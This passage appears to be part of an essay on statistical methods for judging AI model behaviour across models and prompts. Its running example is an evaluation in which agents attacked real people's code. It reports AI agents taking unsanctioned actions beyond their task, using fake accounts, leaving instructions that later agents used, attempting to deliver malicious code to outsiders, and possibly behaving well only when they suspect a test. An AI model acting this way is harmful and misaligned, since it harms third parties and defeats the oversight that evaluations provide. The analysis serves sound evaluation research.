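| Statement | Form | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Under prompt p, model A does this more often than model B | Repeated runs of both models on the same text and a direct test of the difference |
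| Average | Over these prompts, A does this in a given share of runs | A declared list of prompts with their weights, and an interval that reflects the number of prompts |
| Robustness | A does this under nearly all the prompts tried | Separate results for each prompt, from a set varied enough to produce exceptions |
| Pair | A does this under p | Repeated runs of that one combination |

The easiest claim to support is one about a particular model with a particular prompt. Mythos 5 attacked in all 25 samples when the prompt included all the clarifications, which gives a 95 per cent interval of 86 to 100 per cent for the true attack rate. With the prohibition added, the interval is 3 to 31 per cent.

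The original incident is weak evidence of a difference between Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. If the runs were independent, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in fifty. But AISI reports that one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. The replay gives a much better comparison of Mythos 5 and Opus 5.5, because both continued from the same text.

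For averages, Järviniemi and colleagues ran a second experiment with 100 simulated scenarios. In each one, a model faced a cybersecurity challenge with a specified target, after a summary of earlier failed attempts. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge:

| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60 |
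| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32 |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7 |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3 |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0 |

GPT-6 Astra's figure may not reflect how it would behave on a real network, because it stated in 89 per cent of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. Opus 4.8 ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs and might have gone further with more.

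The precision of an average depends on the number of scenarios as well as the number of runs. If every scenario either always or never led Mythos 5 to attempt delivery, the standard error of the 60 per cent average would be 4.9 points, and repeating the scenarios more often would not reduce it. If the scenario made no difference, the standard error would be 2.2 points.

An average rate may not show whether a behaviour is robust across prompts. An average of 60 per cent across 100 scenarios could mean that 60 always trigger the behaviour and 40 never do, or that each triggers it 60 per cent of the time. The claim "Mythos 5 does this under nearly all prompts" would be false in the first case. In the second, it would be true in the sense that every scenario can trigger the behaviour, though any single run might not show it.

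It is easier to show that a behaviour is robustly absent, though the claim still depends on how varied the tested prompts are. Opus 5.5 attempted no delivery in three runs of each scenario, so we can be 95 per cent confident that at most 3 per cent of similar scenarios would produce an attempt in three runs. GPT-5.5 also made no attempts, but its stated reasons for stopping were mostly practical obstacles, whereas Opus 5.5's were mostly that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. If those reasons reflect why the models stopped, GPT-5.5 might well attack in scenarios with fewer obstacles.

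### When only one side varies

If the researchers had replayed the incident only with Mythos 5, they would have seen the attack rate fall from 100 to 12 per cent when they added the prohibition, and could reasonably have concluded that the prompt caused the attacks. If they had instead kept the text fixed and changed only the model, the rate would have fallen from 100 per cent on Mythos 5 to zero on Opus 5.5, and they could reasonably have attributed the attacks to the model's character. Both experiments are sound, but neither is enough to support the conclusion drawn from it.

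Blaming a prompt for a model's behaviour, as happened with Grok, implies that other models would behave similarly if given that prompt. If the behaviour is instead credited to the model's character, it should also appear under other prompts. Testing the persona and memory files on only one model would have been misleading too, because they helped Gemma but not GLM.

Mythos 5.1 attempted delivery in 0.3 per cent of runs in the 100 scenarios, yet in the replay it frequently continued the attack, even in conditions where it answered, when asked, that doing so would harm real people. Part of the gap arises because the replay also counted preparations for an attack. Even so, each experiment on its own would suggest a quite different character for the model, so a claim about its character based on only one of them could easily be wrong.

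The effect credited to the prompt also depends on what is measured within a single experiment. Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 directly about the attack at each level of clarification. After about four clarifications, it said more often than not that attacking would be harmful and out of scope. The clarifications strongly affected these answers but had no detectable effect on the model's attack rate.

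### Better training or awareness of the test

Most later Anthropic models did much better than Mythos 5 in the 100 scenarios. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggests better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognized a test. Mythos 5 considered in only 2 per cent of runs that the task might test its alignment, and the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently credit the improvement to alignment.

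Both explanations place the cause in the model, but they predict different results across models and prompts. If training made the newer models more careful in general, they should also hold back in scenarios that don't look like tests. This would be a main effect of the model, at least over scenarios of this kind. If they hold back because they detect the test, their advantage should shrink or disappear when they fail to detect it. This would be an interaction between the model and how test-like the prompt appears. The distinction matters because AISI (2026) describes alignment as whether a model *reliably* acts as intended, and a model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test would not meet that description.

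The existing data can't settle this because nobody varied how much the scenarios looked like tests. Researchers could write versions of the same scenarios that are easier and harder to recognize as tests, check how often each model suspects a test, and compare Mythos 5 with its successors on both versions. Until then, the contrasts and averages hold for the scenarios tested, but predicting how the newer models will behave in ordinary use needs more evidence.

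### Responsibility

An outcome has too many causes for causation alone to settle who is to blame. If the maintainer had never published the project, Mythos 5 could not have attacked it, so publishing it also passes the counterfactual test, yet nobody would hold the maintainer responsible. Responsibility usually depends on who could have foreseen the outcome and who could have changed it.

The institute contributed to the incident on both counts, by its own account. It had deliberately turned on internet access and turned off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. AISI writes that this risk had been acceptable with earlier generations of models, but that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". It also hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because this had not seemed necessary for models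 with alignment training. Some of the task instructions were faulty and made the challenge look impossible within the rules, though some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions.

Cutting off internet access would have stopped all 19 actions without any change to the prompt or the model. People debating which of the two to blame can overlook this remedy, even though it is the easiest.

Anthropic is responsible for a different reason, which is that it trained the model and could train the next one differently. Neither party's responsibility reduces the other's. An evaluator can be fully responsible for leaving a network open while the developer is fully responsible for a model that attacks strangers through it.

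Responsibility can also change while the causes stay the same. An evaluator who repeated the July test today, with the same models, prompts and network, would get about the same attack rates. But the evaluator would be far more to blame, because anyone who has read the incident report could foresee the result.

### The case for averages

Averages are still worth computing, because people have to choose models and prompts before they have seen every combination. A developer who builds a product on one model doesn't know what the product's users will write, and someone who publishes a prompt doesn't know which models others will run it on.

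For such a choice, the main effect is exactly the right quantity. If prompts arrive at random from some population, the expected readout of model m is

average over p of [c + a(m) + b(p) + i(m,p)] = c + a(m)

because both the prompt effects and a model's interactions average zero over the prompts. However large the interactions are, the model with the highest main effect has the best expected result. An evaluator who had to let one of the eight models loose on an unknown challenge would have every reason to prefer one with a rate of 0.3 per cent to one with 60.

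The argument requires the prompts in the average to resemble future prompts in kind and frequency, so Lewontin's point applies again. It also requires results to add up across cases, so that a good result in one makes up for a bad result in another. The second condition is reasonable for the quality of product recommendations but not for attacks on strangers. GPT-5.6 Sol's 7 per cent amounts to about 35 attempts in 500 runs. They could come from 7 scenarios that trigger an attempt in every run or from 35 that trigger one in one run out of five. An operator could screen out 7 known dangerous scenarios much more easily than a risk spread over 35.

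Averages also remain useful once someone starts to test a particular pair. After n runs of one cell, the best estimate of its true value combines the cell's own average with the additive prediction. If the interactions have variance τ² and single runs have variance σ², the weight on the cell's own average is

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

and the additive prediction gets the remaining 1 − w. This assumes that the main effects are already well known. With the variance components from the bottle experiment, a single run deserves a weight of 0.53 for originality and only 0.24 for the number of ideas. After ten runs the weights rise to 0.92 and 0.76. An operator who has run a prompt once on a new model should still rely mostly on the averages to predict how many ideas it will produce, but after ten runs should mostly trust the pair's own results.
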